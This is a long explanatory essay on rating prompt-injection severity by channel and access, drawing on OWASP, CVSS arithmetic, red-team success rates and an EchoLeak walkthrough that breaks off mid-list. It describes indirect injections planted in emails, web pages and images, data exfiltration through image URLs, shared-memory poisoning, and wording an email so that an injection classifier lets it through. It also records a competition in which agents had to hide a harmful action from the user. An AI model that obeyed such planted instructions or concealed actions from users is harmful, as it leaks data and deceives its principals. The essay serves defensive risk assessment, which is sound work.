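# Rating the severity of prompt injection: who can reach the system, and what it is asked about

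## What prompt injection is and what a severity rating decides

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow instructions its operator did not intend. The operator is whoever builds a product on the model, such as a shop with a customer-service chatbot or a firm whose assistant reads incoming email and drafts replies. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security, has put prompt injection first in all three editions of its list of the ten most serious risks in such products. The consequences range from a chatbot writing a poem when it should have stuck to delivery times to an assistant sending private correspondence to a stranger. An organisation uses a severity rating to record which of these cases it faces, and therefore how much effort the defence deserves.

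### One stream of text

A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens, which are short fragments of text. The application assembles a new sequence for each reply. It starts with the operator's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, and adds the conversation so far, the user's latest message, any documents found by a search and the output of any tools the model has used. The model then generates its reply from the whole sequence. *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide from Respan, which sells testing tools for AI agents, explains that nothing in the sequence enforces a boundary between text the operator trusts and text from anywhere else.

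SQL injection is a similar weakness in older software. An attacker types a database command into a form field meant for, say, a surname, and a poorly written program runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the program's own command and the surname to the database separately, so that the database never executes the surname, whatever characters it contains. Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's list, told ReversingLabs, a software-security company, that prompt injection has not proved largely avoidable with sufficient care, although it at first seemed comparable to SQL injection in this respect.

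Developers can mark the untrusted parts of the input, as OWASP advises in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, the entry on the subject in the previous edition of its list. But the mark is part of the same sequence as the text it labels, and it works only to the extent that training has made the model respond to it, so it does not guarantee separation as a parameterised query does. Filters and supervising models offer no guarantee either. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide from a security-training company, notes that filters become less effective against attackers who adapt, and that an attacker can manipulate a second model as well as the first. In 2025 OWASP said it was unclear whether any foolproof prevention existed. HackerDNA reports that OWASP concedes in its 2026 guidance that no reliable prevention exists today.

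### Direct and indirect injection

Direct injection comes from the person using the system. Suppose a public library runs a chatbot with instructions to discuss only opening hours and loans. A visitor asks it to ignore that limit and write a limerick about cats, and it does. This harms nobody, but the visitor has overridden the library's instructions.

An indirect injection is an instruction placed in content the model reads, such as an email, a web page or a document, usually by someone other than the user. In a mild example from OWASP, a company puts an instruction in a job advertisement to identify applications produced with AI. An applicant who doesn't know about the instruction uses a language model to improve a CV and triggers the company's check. The company didn't need access to the applicant's chatbot to do this.

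That difference in access matters a lot for grading. A direct attacker needs an account or an open chat window. An indirect attacker needs only a way to place text on some channel, meaning any route by which text reaches the model. OWASP adds that either kind of injection may be accidental, as the applicant's was, and that the text can be invisible to people as long as the model parses it. An instruction hidden in an image can work, so a human reviewer who sees nothing odd in the incoming documents has not ruled out injection.

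OWASP treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in which the input makes the model disregard its safety protocols entirely, though people often use the two terms as synonyms. For a rater, the useful distinction is that a jailbreak defeats restrictions the model's developer trained in, such as those against helping to build a weapon, while other injections leave those restrictions intact. Forwarding an email, for example, is innocent in itself, and safety training gives the model little reason to refuse it, so a model that resists jailbreaks well can still forward the wrong email to the wrong person.

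A model can give a wrong answer without any attacker. It may invent a fact or reproduce a bias in its training data, and OWASP lists such failures under misinformation, separately from prompt injection. In one of OWASP's prompt injection scenarios, an attacker alters a document in a company's repository, and the assistant that retrieves it gives misleading results, which a reader could easily mistake for ordinary errors. Because the attacker can choose the error for profit and expect it to recur whenever a query retrieves the document, an error rate from routine testing does not measure the danger.

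### What a rating decides

Security teams cannot fix every weakness at once, so they use severity ratings to decide which to fix first. A rating can also decide whether a product ships, if the organisation forbids release above a certain severity, and it determines which controls are compulsory. OWASP's recommendations include human approval for high-risk actions, the narrowest permissions that the job allows and regular simulated attacks, all of which cost money or make the product less convenient. It would be reckless to waive these controls for an assistant that can make payments, but wasteful to require all of them for the library's chatbot.

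An organisation needs to know whether it is giving an **exposure rating**, which grades a system's design before anyone knows of an attack on it, or a **finding rating**, which grades one demonstrated attack. For the assistant that reads incoming email, the exposure rating rests on facts from the design documents: anyone on the internet can write to the mailbox, and the assistant can read old correspondence and send replies. A finding rating starts from a tester's report that a particular message made the assistant send out a particular file. OWASP cites a similar finding, listed as CVE-2024-5184 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, in which an attacker could inject prompts into an email assistant, reach sensitive information and manipulate the content of emails.

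Fixing a finding does not by itself lower the exposure rating. After the developer blocks the tester's message, the mailbox is still open to the next one. A clean test does not lower the rating much either. Respan warns that a test campaign covers one scope with one budget, so a strong result means only that the testers confirmed no severe problem within that scope. A finding can raise the exposure rating if it reveals a channel or permission that the designers had forgotten. Findings and exposure ratings also need different standards of proof. According to HackerDNA, many bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, either exclude model behaviour or accept prompt injection only where the researcher can show an impact on a connected system. That standard is sensible for findings, but if exposure ratings used it, no system could be rated until somebody had broken into it.

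A severity rating combines likelihood, how easily an attack can succeed, with impact, how bad the result would be. If anyone can get a library's chatbot to write a limerick, the likelihood is high, but the severity is low because there is almost no impact. An attack that empties a bank account but requires a stolen password and a careless clerk is harder to rate, because its impact is high and its likelihood is low. Scoring methods differ mainly in how they weigh likelihood against impact.

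The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, is the standard measure of severity for ordinary software flaws. Scores run from 0 to 10, and 9.0 or more counts as critical. The analyst assesses whether the attacker can work across a network, what privileges the attacker must already hold, whether a victim has to do something, and how far the attack damages the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data and systems. HackerDNA mentions two authentication flaws, both scored 9.3, in software that AI applications use to store and retrieve documents. The basic score reflects how easy an attack is but not how likely someone is to try one, and it doesn't depend on which organisation runs the software. CVSS also requires a specific flaw to score, so it is better suited to rating individual findings than a system's exposure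 to attack. AIVSS, OWASP's scoring system for AI agents, adds to a CVSS score according to what the agent can do.

### Two rules for adjusting the grade

Someone who has to grade a system quickly will be tempted by two adjustments:

- Restricting use to internal users lowers the grade.
- A critical domain raises it.

The internal-user rule is based on how likely an attack is. Every system has a deployment boundary, which separates the people who can use it from those who cannot. If only signed-in employees can use the system, most potential attackers cannot reach the chat box. Employees also have reasons not to attack, since they are identifiable, under contract and have something to lose. Indirect injection is still a concern because the attacker doesn't need a login.

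The critical-domain rule concerns the impact part of a severity rating. Domain criticality is how much harm a wrong, leaked or withheld answer can do in the subject the system is asked about. A wrong dose of medicine, for example, does more harm than a wrong opening hour. It is less clear how much the subject adds to severity once the rater has counted the system's reach, meaning the data it can read and the actions it can take. A medical chatbot that can only quote a public leaflet may deserve a lower rating than an office assistant with access to everyone's files.

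OWASP's 2025 entry supports the critical-domain rule more than the internal-user rule. According to the entry, the severity and nature of a successful injection's impact depend largely on the business context in which the model operates and the agency its designers gave it. Business context surely includes the subject matter, and OWASP lists the manipulation of critical decisions among the possible outcomes, along with the disclosure of sensitive information and the execution of commands in connected systems. The internal-user rule has very little support, because OWASP's statement is about attacks that have already succeeded, and a login page can prevent attacks but doesn't reduce the harm from those that succeed. Neither rule includes agency, which is an early reason to doubt that the two are enough.

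The 2026 entry is consistent with this. According to Respan, it lists three features of a deployment that make injection worse: trusted and untrusted text share one context, memory carries an injection into later sessions, and the system can turn an output into a real action. None of these features concerns how many people use the system or who employs those people.

### OWASP's 2026 ranking and the missing incidents

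OWASP (2026) published the current edition of its list on 3 August 2026. The order below comes from SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, and the 2025 positions come from Respan's comparison of the editions.

| 2026 | Risk | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 |
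| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 |

Excessive agency, which covers systems with more functions, permissions or autonomy than their job requires, had the most informative change in position. Practitioners' votes and the incident data both supported that change.

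Earlier lists relied on practitioners' judgement alone. For the 2026 edition, the project tested that judgement against thousands of real incidents, Wilson said in the press release from OWASP (2026). According to ReversingLabs, the project gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and built classifiers to read them. Of these records, 6,639 (86 per cent) had enough detail to sort. The practitioners' vote then counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. The project leaders reasoned that a single noisy year of data should not overturn practitioners' collective judgement, but that a quarter was still enough to move an entry where the vote and the incident data differed widely.

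Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP ranks prompt injection first, but admits that incident counts alone would not have put it in the top ten. OWASP's explanation is that teams defend hard against injection, so few clean exploits reach a public database and the count understates the danger. This may well be right, but the count can't confirm it, because the record would be just as thin if successful attacks were rare for other reasons. The count may also be low because a database files an injection under its result, such as a data leak, or because the victim of an indirect injection never notices it.

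By contrast, *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, an article by the application-security vendor Invicti, reports that few practitioners ranked misinformation highly, yet it came close to first in the incident data. No other entry shows so large a gap. This gives some support for taking the domain seriously, because it suggests that plausible wrong answers already do damage without an attacker.

The first-place ranking is mostly a professional judgement about applications in general, and it cannot be used to grade any one of them. The library's chatbot and the payment assistant fall under the same top entry. OWASP's practical advice is to limit impact by assuming that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instructions, and restricting what the model may do and what its outputs may reach. Dave Hayes of the software company FusionAuth made the case for this to ReversingLabs, saying that nobody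 can guarantee a model won't be fooled, but permissions can be deterministic even when the model is not. Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, objects that cutting an AI system's agency also cuts its ability to find and close its own security gaps. His objection is about how much agency to allow, and it doesn't remove the need to know how much a system has.

Likelihood is the harder part of a severity rating to estimate. Public records of attacks are too few and too ambiguous to give a base rate, so a rater has to estimate likelihood from the system's design, starting with who can get text to the model and how.

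## Listing the channels and grading direct and indirect injection separately

A table with one row per channel records who can get text to the model and what follows if they abuse it. The procedure has four steps:

1. List every channel.
2. Name the widest group of people who can write to each one.
3. Name the people who bear the harm if someone abuses it.
4. Give each channel its own row and its own grade.

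Suppose a manufacturer with 2,000 employees runs an internal assistant. Employees sign in and type questions. The assistant answers from the staff handbook, searches a shared drive, summarises each employee's incoming email and can send messages on that employee's behalf. The grades below are provisional.

| Channel | Kind of injection | Widest group that can write to it | Who bears the harm | Grade |
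|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat box | Direct | Every signed-in employee | Usually nobody except the user | Low |
| Staff handbook | Indirect | Four editors in human resources | Any employee who asks about policy | Low |
| Shared drive | Indirect | Every employee, plus the outside authors of files they save there | Any employee whose search returns the file, and the firm | Medium |
| Incoming email | Indirect | Anyone who knows or guesses an address | The recipient, the firm and everyone whose messages are in the mailbox | High |

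All four rows describe one assistant behind one login page. Their average grade would be something like "medium", even though any stranger with an email account can attempt the worst attack in the table. Attackers pick the channel that suits them, so the assistant's overall grade should be that of its worst row. Separate rows also show what a fix achieves. If the firm stops the assistant from reading outside mail, the grade in the last row improves a great deal, but the grade for the shared drive doesn't change.

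### Finding the channels and the people behind them

Some channels are easy to miss when listing them because they don't resemble messages. *LLM Prompt Injection*, an undated guide for developers, counts application error logs as external input, along with fields that other users fill in, such as an address or a job title. For the manufacturer's assistant, the email row has to cover subject lines, senders' display names and attachments as well as the message body.

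*Adversarial Threat Vectors and Risk Mitigation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Ward and Harguess, 2025) examines an assistant much like this one, which lets employees ask about a firm's policies, manuals and historical records. Its entry points include document uploads and the search index. The index stores each document as a list of numbers so that the system can find passages by meaning. An attacker who can alter the index can change what the assistant retrieves without editing any document. The index needs its own row if the engineers who maintain it are a different group from the people who edit the files.

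The second step is to identify the widest group of writers, because the usual group can be misleading. Four people edit the handbook, but if one of its pages automatically copies travel advice from an insurer's website, the insurer's web editors can write to it too, and so can anyone who breaks into that site. The shared drive has this problem all the time, because whenever an employee saves a supplier's brochure there, the assistant can read the supplier's words. Ward and Harguess call such an employee an unwitting insider and point out that insiders, malicious or not, are already past the reconnaissance and discovery stages that slow an outsider down. A drive that only employees can edit may therefore contain text by thousands of people who have never worked for the firm, so it gets a medium grade here and the handbook a low one.

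The guide's third step is to determine whether the feature uses nobody's data, the current user's, or other people's as well. According to the guide, injection becomes a security risk only when a system combines untrusted input with something worth abusing, such as private data or the power to change records. The exception is deception, which needs only the untrusted input. So the handbook row can't drop to zero even if the assistant only quotes the handbook, because an altered page on parental leave could mislead every employee who asks about it.

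### Whose permissions the attacker uses

An employee who attacks through the chat box can usually make the assistant do only what they could already do themselves, such as open a file they have access to. The odd output appears in their own session, and the activity is logged under their name.

Indirect injection can succeed without the attacker having an account or the user doing anything wrong. For example, a stranger emails a sales manager what looks like an ordinary enquiry, with an instruction to the model further down. The next morning, the manager asks the assistant for a summary of the overnight mail. The assistant reads the message, follows the instruction, searches the drive with the manager's permissions and sends what it finds to an outside address. Researchers demonstrated a similar email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant.

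An attacker may be able to steal data even if the assistant has no permission to send anything. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a user asks for a summary of a web page, and hidden instructions in the page make the model insert an image whose address points to the attacker's server. When the image loads, the request can carry the private conversation to that server.

Indirect attacks also scale in a way that direct ones don't. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, observes in its system card for Claude Opus 5 (the document reporting its tests of the model) that a single instruction in a public web page or shared document can compromise any agent that processes it, without the attacker having to single out a user. In a direct attack the user is the attacker, but the victims of an indirect attack may never find out about it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*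 (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that marks an email about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary. The user sees nothing wrong with the summary and misses the deadline.

### When direct injection is still serious

The low grade for the chat box depends on the harm staying inside the attacker's own session, and it can spread beyond that session in several ways.

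Memory is one channel, since some assistants save notes from one conversation and use them in later ones. If the notes are private to each user, an employee who plants an instruction mostly affects their own future sessions. If all employees share one memory, the same instruction can steer the answers that colleagues receive later. The injection is direct when the employee enters it and indirect when it reaches colleagues, so shared memory needs its own row, with everyone who can use the chat box listed as a writer.

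Another is an over-privileged service account. Programs often log in to a database with their own account, and developers tend to give that account broad access because it is easier. If the manufacturer's assistant can read the whole payroll, an employee with no right to see salaries may be able to get them by asking in the right way. *LLM Prompt Injection* recommends shared authorisation, in which the assistant acts under the user's own login session and can access only what the user can. Shared authorisation is a strong reason to lower the direct rating but a much weaker reason to lower the indirect one, because the sender of a malicious email wants what the victim's login can open.

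A third case is a chatbot that speaks to the public in the firm's name. A customer who induces it to promise a refund or insult a competitor has gained no access, but can publish the exchange, and the firm then has to disown or honour what the chatbot said. The manufacturer's internal assistant carries little of this risk. Misuse can also cost the firm money directly. The guide's author has heard of people running up bills of as much as $25,000 by using a company's model for their own purposes.

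In OWASP's scenario for direct injection, an attacker tells a customer-support chatbot to ignore its guidelines, query private data stores and send emails. Anyone can open that chat window, and the chatbot can do things that no customer can, so its chat row should be rated as high as the manufacturer's email row.

### Text that an employee pastes in

Suppose a supplier's long email contains malicious instructions, and an employee pastes it into the chat box and asks the model to shorten it. OWASP defines direct injection as injection through the user's prompt, so on a strict reading this is direct. But an outsider wrote the malicious text, and the employee is the victim. A rater needs to know who the attacker is and whose permissions the attacker gets, and on both counts the case belongs with indirect injection. The job applicant who triggered a company's hidden instruction was probably in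 the same position, having given a model the job advertisement to work from.

Pasted text should have a fifth row in the table, for two reasons. First, developers train models to give a user's message more authority than a document, and a pasted email arrives as part of the user's message. Second, some defences check other channels. Anthropic, for example, runs probes that inspect tool results for anything resembling an injected instruction before the model acts on them. Pasted text isn't a tool result, so a check at that point alone would miss it.

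However, the attacker has to wait for an employee to copy the text, and the employee may notice something strange in it if the text is visible. A medium grade seems about right for the manufacturer. Files that employees upload to the chat belong in the same row.

### Measured success rates

Several tests have measured both kinds of injection on the same models, and indirect attacks succeeded more often in all of them. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that when OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol against its automated attacker, GPT-Red, 3.77 per cent of indirect attacks succeeded, compared with about 0.05 per cent of direct ones, a ratio of roughly 75 to 1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the newer model withstood 99.99 per cent of direct attacks and 99.79 per cent of indirect ones, so 0.01 and 0.21 per cent succeeded.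 The first of these success rates is so small that rounding could considerably change the ratio between them.

The gap was smaller in a large public competition the year before. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 people against 22 models. When participants tried to make an agent breach confidentiality, 7.8 per cent of direct attacks and 29.8 per cent of indirect ones succeeded. For prohibited content, the rates were 4.8 and 15.9 per cent. People chose these attacks, while a program generated OpenAI's, so the agreement between the two results is some evidence that indirect attacks succeed more often. It doesn't show which kind is more severe, since a successful direct attack in such a test may harm nobody.

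The most detailed figures on indirect injection come from a competition hosted by the security firm Gray Swan and reported by Dziemian and colleagues. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Each participant controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email or a code comment, and had to make the agent take a specified harmful action. In nearly every scenario, the agent's final reply also had to hide the action from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, in some 12,000 attempts, to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 19,600. Attacks succeeded 4.82 per cent of the time on agents that call tools, 3.13 per cent on agents that operate a computer's screen and 2.51 per cent on coding agents.

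Dziemian and colleagues regard these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because their participants could read the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. A stranger who emails the manufacturer would have to guess both. The low rates also need careful reading, since participants still broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. Across the 13 models, scores on a hard science test correlated only weakly with attack success, and the correlation was not statistically significant.

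Attack success rates from different tests are hard to compare, even when the tests share a name. Anthropic ran 1,130 attacks collected by Gray Swan and found that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0 per cent of the time. OpenAI used a larger set of 1,810 attacks from the same firm and got 27.0 per cent for the same model. The ranking of models can also reverse. In OpenAI's tests, Sol was the weakest of the three GPT-5.6 models, behind Terra at 3.32 per cent and Luna at 2.94. In Anthropic's test, Sol was the strongest, with Terra at 30.4 per cent and Luna at 43.9.

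### Why a rate per attempt understates the risk

An attacker who can send one email can send a hundred, and needs only one of them to work. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't affect the chances of another, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

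1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 1 per cent and *n* at 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. So a defence that stops 99 attacks in 100 is more likely than not to fail against somebody who tries a hundred times. Even with *p* at 0.2 per cent, an attacker who made a thousand attempts would have about an 86 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

The table compares published results with the formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's results for that model against especially strong attacks. The news site VentureBeat reports Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface without safeguards. The remaining rows come from Anthropic's test with 1,130 attacks. The last column applies the formula to the single-attempt rate.

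| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts, measured | Repeated attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% in 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3% |

Repetition helps the attacker in every row, but always by less than the formula predicts, because a published rate is usually an average over scenarios of very different difficulty. Anthropic's computer-use test of Opus 5 is an extreme case. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54 per cent) succeeded. All 15 successes were in one scenario, where the success rate was 7.5 per cent. Applied to the average rate, the formula predicts successes in about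 nine of the 14 scenarios.

This matters for an exposure rating because an organisation runs one particular system, not an average of 14. If its system resembles the vulnerable scenario, the true rate is many times the published average, and an attack will probably succeed within a few dozen attempts. If it resembles one of the others, 200 attempts may achieve nothing. The organisation can't know which case applies unless it has tested its own system.

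Treating attempts as independent can also understate the attacker's chance of success, because attackers learn. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts for all 13 models, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. For some models, successes rose more steeply after several thousand attempts, possibly because someone had found an effective strategy and reused it. But repeated attempts also raise the chance that someone notices, as Anthropic points out, and a real attacker seldom gets to practise on the target.

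The grade should therefore include the number of attempts, which differs from row to row. An employee who tries a hundred variations in the chat box leaves a hundred entries under their own name, and *LLM Prompt Injection* recommends limiting how often each user can send requests for this reason. A stranger can send a hundred emails from a hundred addresses to a hundred recipients. However, the employee sees every reply and can adjust the next attempt, while a stranger may learn nothing unless an attack works. For the manufacturer's assistant, easy, anonymous repetition probably outweighs the lack of feedback, because attackers can rehearse on their own copy of a commercial model before they send anything.

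### How far defences hold

A defence that does very well against a fixed list of known attacks can still do badly against people who adapt to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) is the usual reference for this point, and Dziemian and colleagues cite it as evidence that adaptive attacks easily get past defences with a reported attack success rate of zero. *The Attacker Moves Second* included a prize competition in which people attacked 10 models and five defences. An attack counted only if the agent completed both the attacker's task and the user's, which is roughly what it takes for a victim not to notice.

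*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds based on the defending model's responses. The attacker made more than 20,000 attacks on nine defensive set-ups, and every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with their default safety settings on, revealed every secret the testers had planted. The exception was a filter in ordinary program code that checked each response before the user saw it and let nothing through in 15,000 attacks.

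That record is impressive, but the task is narrow. A program can look for a secret if the operator knows in advance what the secret is. The manufacturer could use such a filter to keep a password out of the assistant's replies, but no similar check would recognise a wrong answer about parental leave, or a harmful email to an outside address, since such emails can also be legitimate. The filter therefore justifies a lower grade only for the harm it checks for.

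Safeguards outside the model can do more than that, at least in their developers' tests. In an earlier post on browser use, Anthropic reports that 8.0 per cent of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded with no safeguards, 7.6 per cent with the old ones and 1.4 per cent with improved ones. In the coding tests for Opus 5, where the attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, probes cut the attack success rate from 0.56 to 0.18 per cent and the number of scenarios broken from 13 to four. The probes made no clear difference to Opus 5 in the computer-use test, where the same number of scenarios were broken with and without them.

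The best published result is for browsing. Anthropic tested material from professional attackers in 129 scenarios, with 10 attempts in each. Without safeguards, Opus 5 failed in 11 scenarios and Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, failed in 71. Neither model failed in any scenario once Anthropic switched on what it calls auto mode, which combines the probes with a second check that blocks dangerous actions before they are carried out. Because Mythos 5 failed so often without safeguards, the safeguards must account for most of its success with auto mode on.

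The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* sets this result beside OpenAI's admission the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved. The headline is stronger than the evidence. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what attackers will try, zero failures would be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a true failure rate of about 2 per cent. The developer also chose the scenarios and ran them in its own product. For another firm's assistant, built on the same model without auto mode, the 11 failures are a better guide than the zero.

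OpenAI's figures show how much the choice of tester can matter. GPT-6 Astra failed 0.21 per cent of GPT-Red's automated tests, and OpenAI used the same approach to train the model to resist attacks. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure in 15 independent attempts would be about 3 per cent. On Gray Swan's attacks, with safeguards on, the measured figure was 8.5 per cent.

A published rate can justify a lower likelihood for a row if the test used the same kind of channel and safeguards as the system being rated, and if the attacker could adapt and try repeatedly. The kind of channel is easy to overlook. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time on a graphical interface. A good coding result therefore doesn't justify lowering the likelihood in the manufacturer's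 email row. Without a test on incoming mail, the firm should leave that likelihood high, because anyone can write to the mailbox.

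## How much restricting access to internal users lowers the rating

Requiring an employee login stops outsiders from typing prompts into an assistant, but they can still send email that the assistant may read. The restriction can therefore lower the severity rating for some channels and not others. Where it does, how much it lowers the rating depends on who has accounts and what the assistant can access for them.

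### The case for a discount

A login reduces the number of people who can attack the chat box to employees, who are named in the logs and could lose their jobs. The firm can also suspend one employee's account without affecting anyone else. An anonymous visitor is much harder to block, because they can come back from another IP address.

The attacks that succeed should also do less harm, because an employee can usually open the same files without the assistant. FIRST, the forum that maintains CVSS, tells analysts to score only the added access or other harm that results from exploiting a flaw. If there is none, the impact is zero, and the formula sets the whole score to zero, however easy the attack was.

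*LLM Prompt Injection*, the guide for developers, also treats restricted access as reducing risk. One of its questions is whether administrators, other employees or users in general can reach a feature. If ordinary employees can, the guide lists an "internal threat". If only administrators can, the only risk it lists is external input, presumably because administrators could already do by hand whatever the assistant does for them. But the guide includes a question about external input whoever the users are.

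### What a login is worth in CVSS

Version 3.1 of CVSS puts a number on the discount. Its measure of how easy an attack is multiplies a constant by four weights:

Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

The attack vector weight is 0.85 for an attack across a network, and the complexity weight is 0.77 for an attack that works repeatedly without special conditions. The privileges weight is 0.85 if the attacker needs no account, 0.62 if they need an ordinary user's account, and 0.27 if they need an administrator's. The user interaction weight is 0.85 if the attacker can succeed alone and 0.62 if a victim has to do something.

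A second equation measures the harm:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

C, I and A stand for the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for no damage, 0.22 for low and 0.56 for high. The analyst adds impact to exploitability, caps the total at 10 and rounds it up to one decimal place. *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, from the US standards institute NIST, has the same equations.

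Suppose an attacker can severely corrupt the answers that an assistant gives to other people, but can't read anything secret or take the assistant offline. The attack works across a network, with low complexity and no action by a victim. CVSS has a shorthand for this, called a vector: AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:U/C:N/I:H/A:N. The impact is 6.42 × 0.56, or 3.595, because only integrity suffers. The login changes one weight in the other equation:

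- With no login, exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887. The total is 7.482, which rounds up to **7.5**.
- With an ordinary login (PR:L in place of PR:N), exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.835. The total is 6.430, which rounds up to **6.5**.

Requiring a login lowers the score by one point. That changes the rating here from high to medium, since FIRST counts scores from 7.0 to 8.9 as high and 4.0 to 6.9 as medium. Because the formula adds exploitability to impact, the reduction stays at about one point however severe the impact is. For example, the score for an attack that completely compromises confidentiality, integrity and availability falls from 9.8 to 8.8.

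Requiring a login lowers the rating by only one point, even though it cuts the number of possible attackers from billions to 2,000, because it reduces the number of serious attackers by a much smaller proportion. Most of those billions would never have attacked this firm, and an outsider who really wants access can steal an account. An insider also knows better than any outsider which files are worth stealing.

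The one-point figure is a judgement. According to FIRST, the group responsible for CVSS assigned real vulnerabilities to severity bands, then worked with the consultancy Deloitte to adjust the formula until its scores matched those bands to within half a point. The group didn't derive the weight of 0.62 from a count of attacks by people with and without accounts, so the weight doesn't measure the share of attacks that a login prevents.

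Putting a system on a private network barely lowers its rating. FIRST says to score the attack vector as "network" even if the attacker has to be on the firm's intranet, so an assistant that anyone in the building can open without signing in still scores 7.5. A lower weight, "adjacent", applies to attacks that must come from the same local network or from a restricted administrative zone, such as one behind a secure VPN. This weight is 0.62, the same as for an ordinary login, so it also lowers the score to 6.5. An assistant that limits access in this way and also requires a login scores 5.7.

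A vendor usually publishes only the base score calculated above, which doesn't reflect the customer's own restrictions. An organisation that buys a chatbot designed for the public and puts it behind a staff login should record the login in the environmental score, where it can change "privileges required" from "none" to "low". An organisation that removes a login the vendor assumed should make the opposite change.

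### Where the discount stops

The weight for privileges depends on the access an attacker needs, which can differ from the access users need to log in. For direct injection, the two are the same, since the attacker is a user. They differ when a stranger sends an email to an employee whose assistant reads the mailbox. The stranger needs no account, so the correct value is "none", as it would be for a chatbot open to the public.

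The table applies the formula to five attacks on the manufacturer's assistant. Each attack is assumed to severely corrupt other people's answers and do nothing else, so that the five are comparable.

| Attack | Privileges the attacker needs | Must a victim act? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider's email, zero-click | None | No | 7.5, high |
| Outsider's email, recipient has to click | None | Yes | 6.5, medium |
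| Employee plants an instruction in a memory shared by all users | Ordinary login | No | 6.5, medium |
| Employee plants an instruction in a file that a colleague has to open | Ordinary login | Yes | 5.7, medium |
| Administrator alters the search index | Administrator's login | No | 4.9, medium |

A zero-click attack succeeds without the victim opening, clicking or approving anything. CVSS gives a victim's action and an ordinary login the same weight of 0.62, so an outsider whose attack needs a click gets the same score as an employee whose attack is zero-click. The two attacks can still differ in likelihood, because a stranger can send the email to all 2,000 employees and needs only one of them to click.

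Each new employee with access to the chat box is another possible direct attacker and another possible victim of injection by email. A firm that extends its assistant from 50 employees to 2,000 gives an outsider forty times as many mailboxes to target, even though only employees can log in.

Raters can disagree about whether the attack requires the victim to act. An assistant that reads mail only when asked won't process the malicious message until the recipient requests a summary or a search. FIRST's definition of user interaction covers a "user-initiated process" in which a separate user must participate, so a strict reader could count that request as user interaction and score the attack at 6.5. Calling the attack "zero-click" implies instead that an ordinary request is part of the system's normal operation and no obstacle to the attacker. The second reading is better for exposure ratings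 because employees use the assistant every day, so the attacker only has to wait for a request.

### EchoLeak

The best-documented attack on an internal assistant exploits EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot (CVE-2025-32711). Copilot answers employees' questions using their mailbox, their stored files, and the firm's internal sites and Teams chats. Only people inside the organisation can open it, but Aim Labs, the research arm of the security company Aim Security, showed that an outsider could use it to steal data by sending one email.

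Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes the path:

1. The attacker sends an email to an employee from any address. Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions should catch it, but the researchers worded the message as though it addressed the human recipient, and the classifier let it through.
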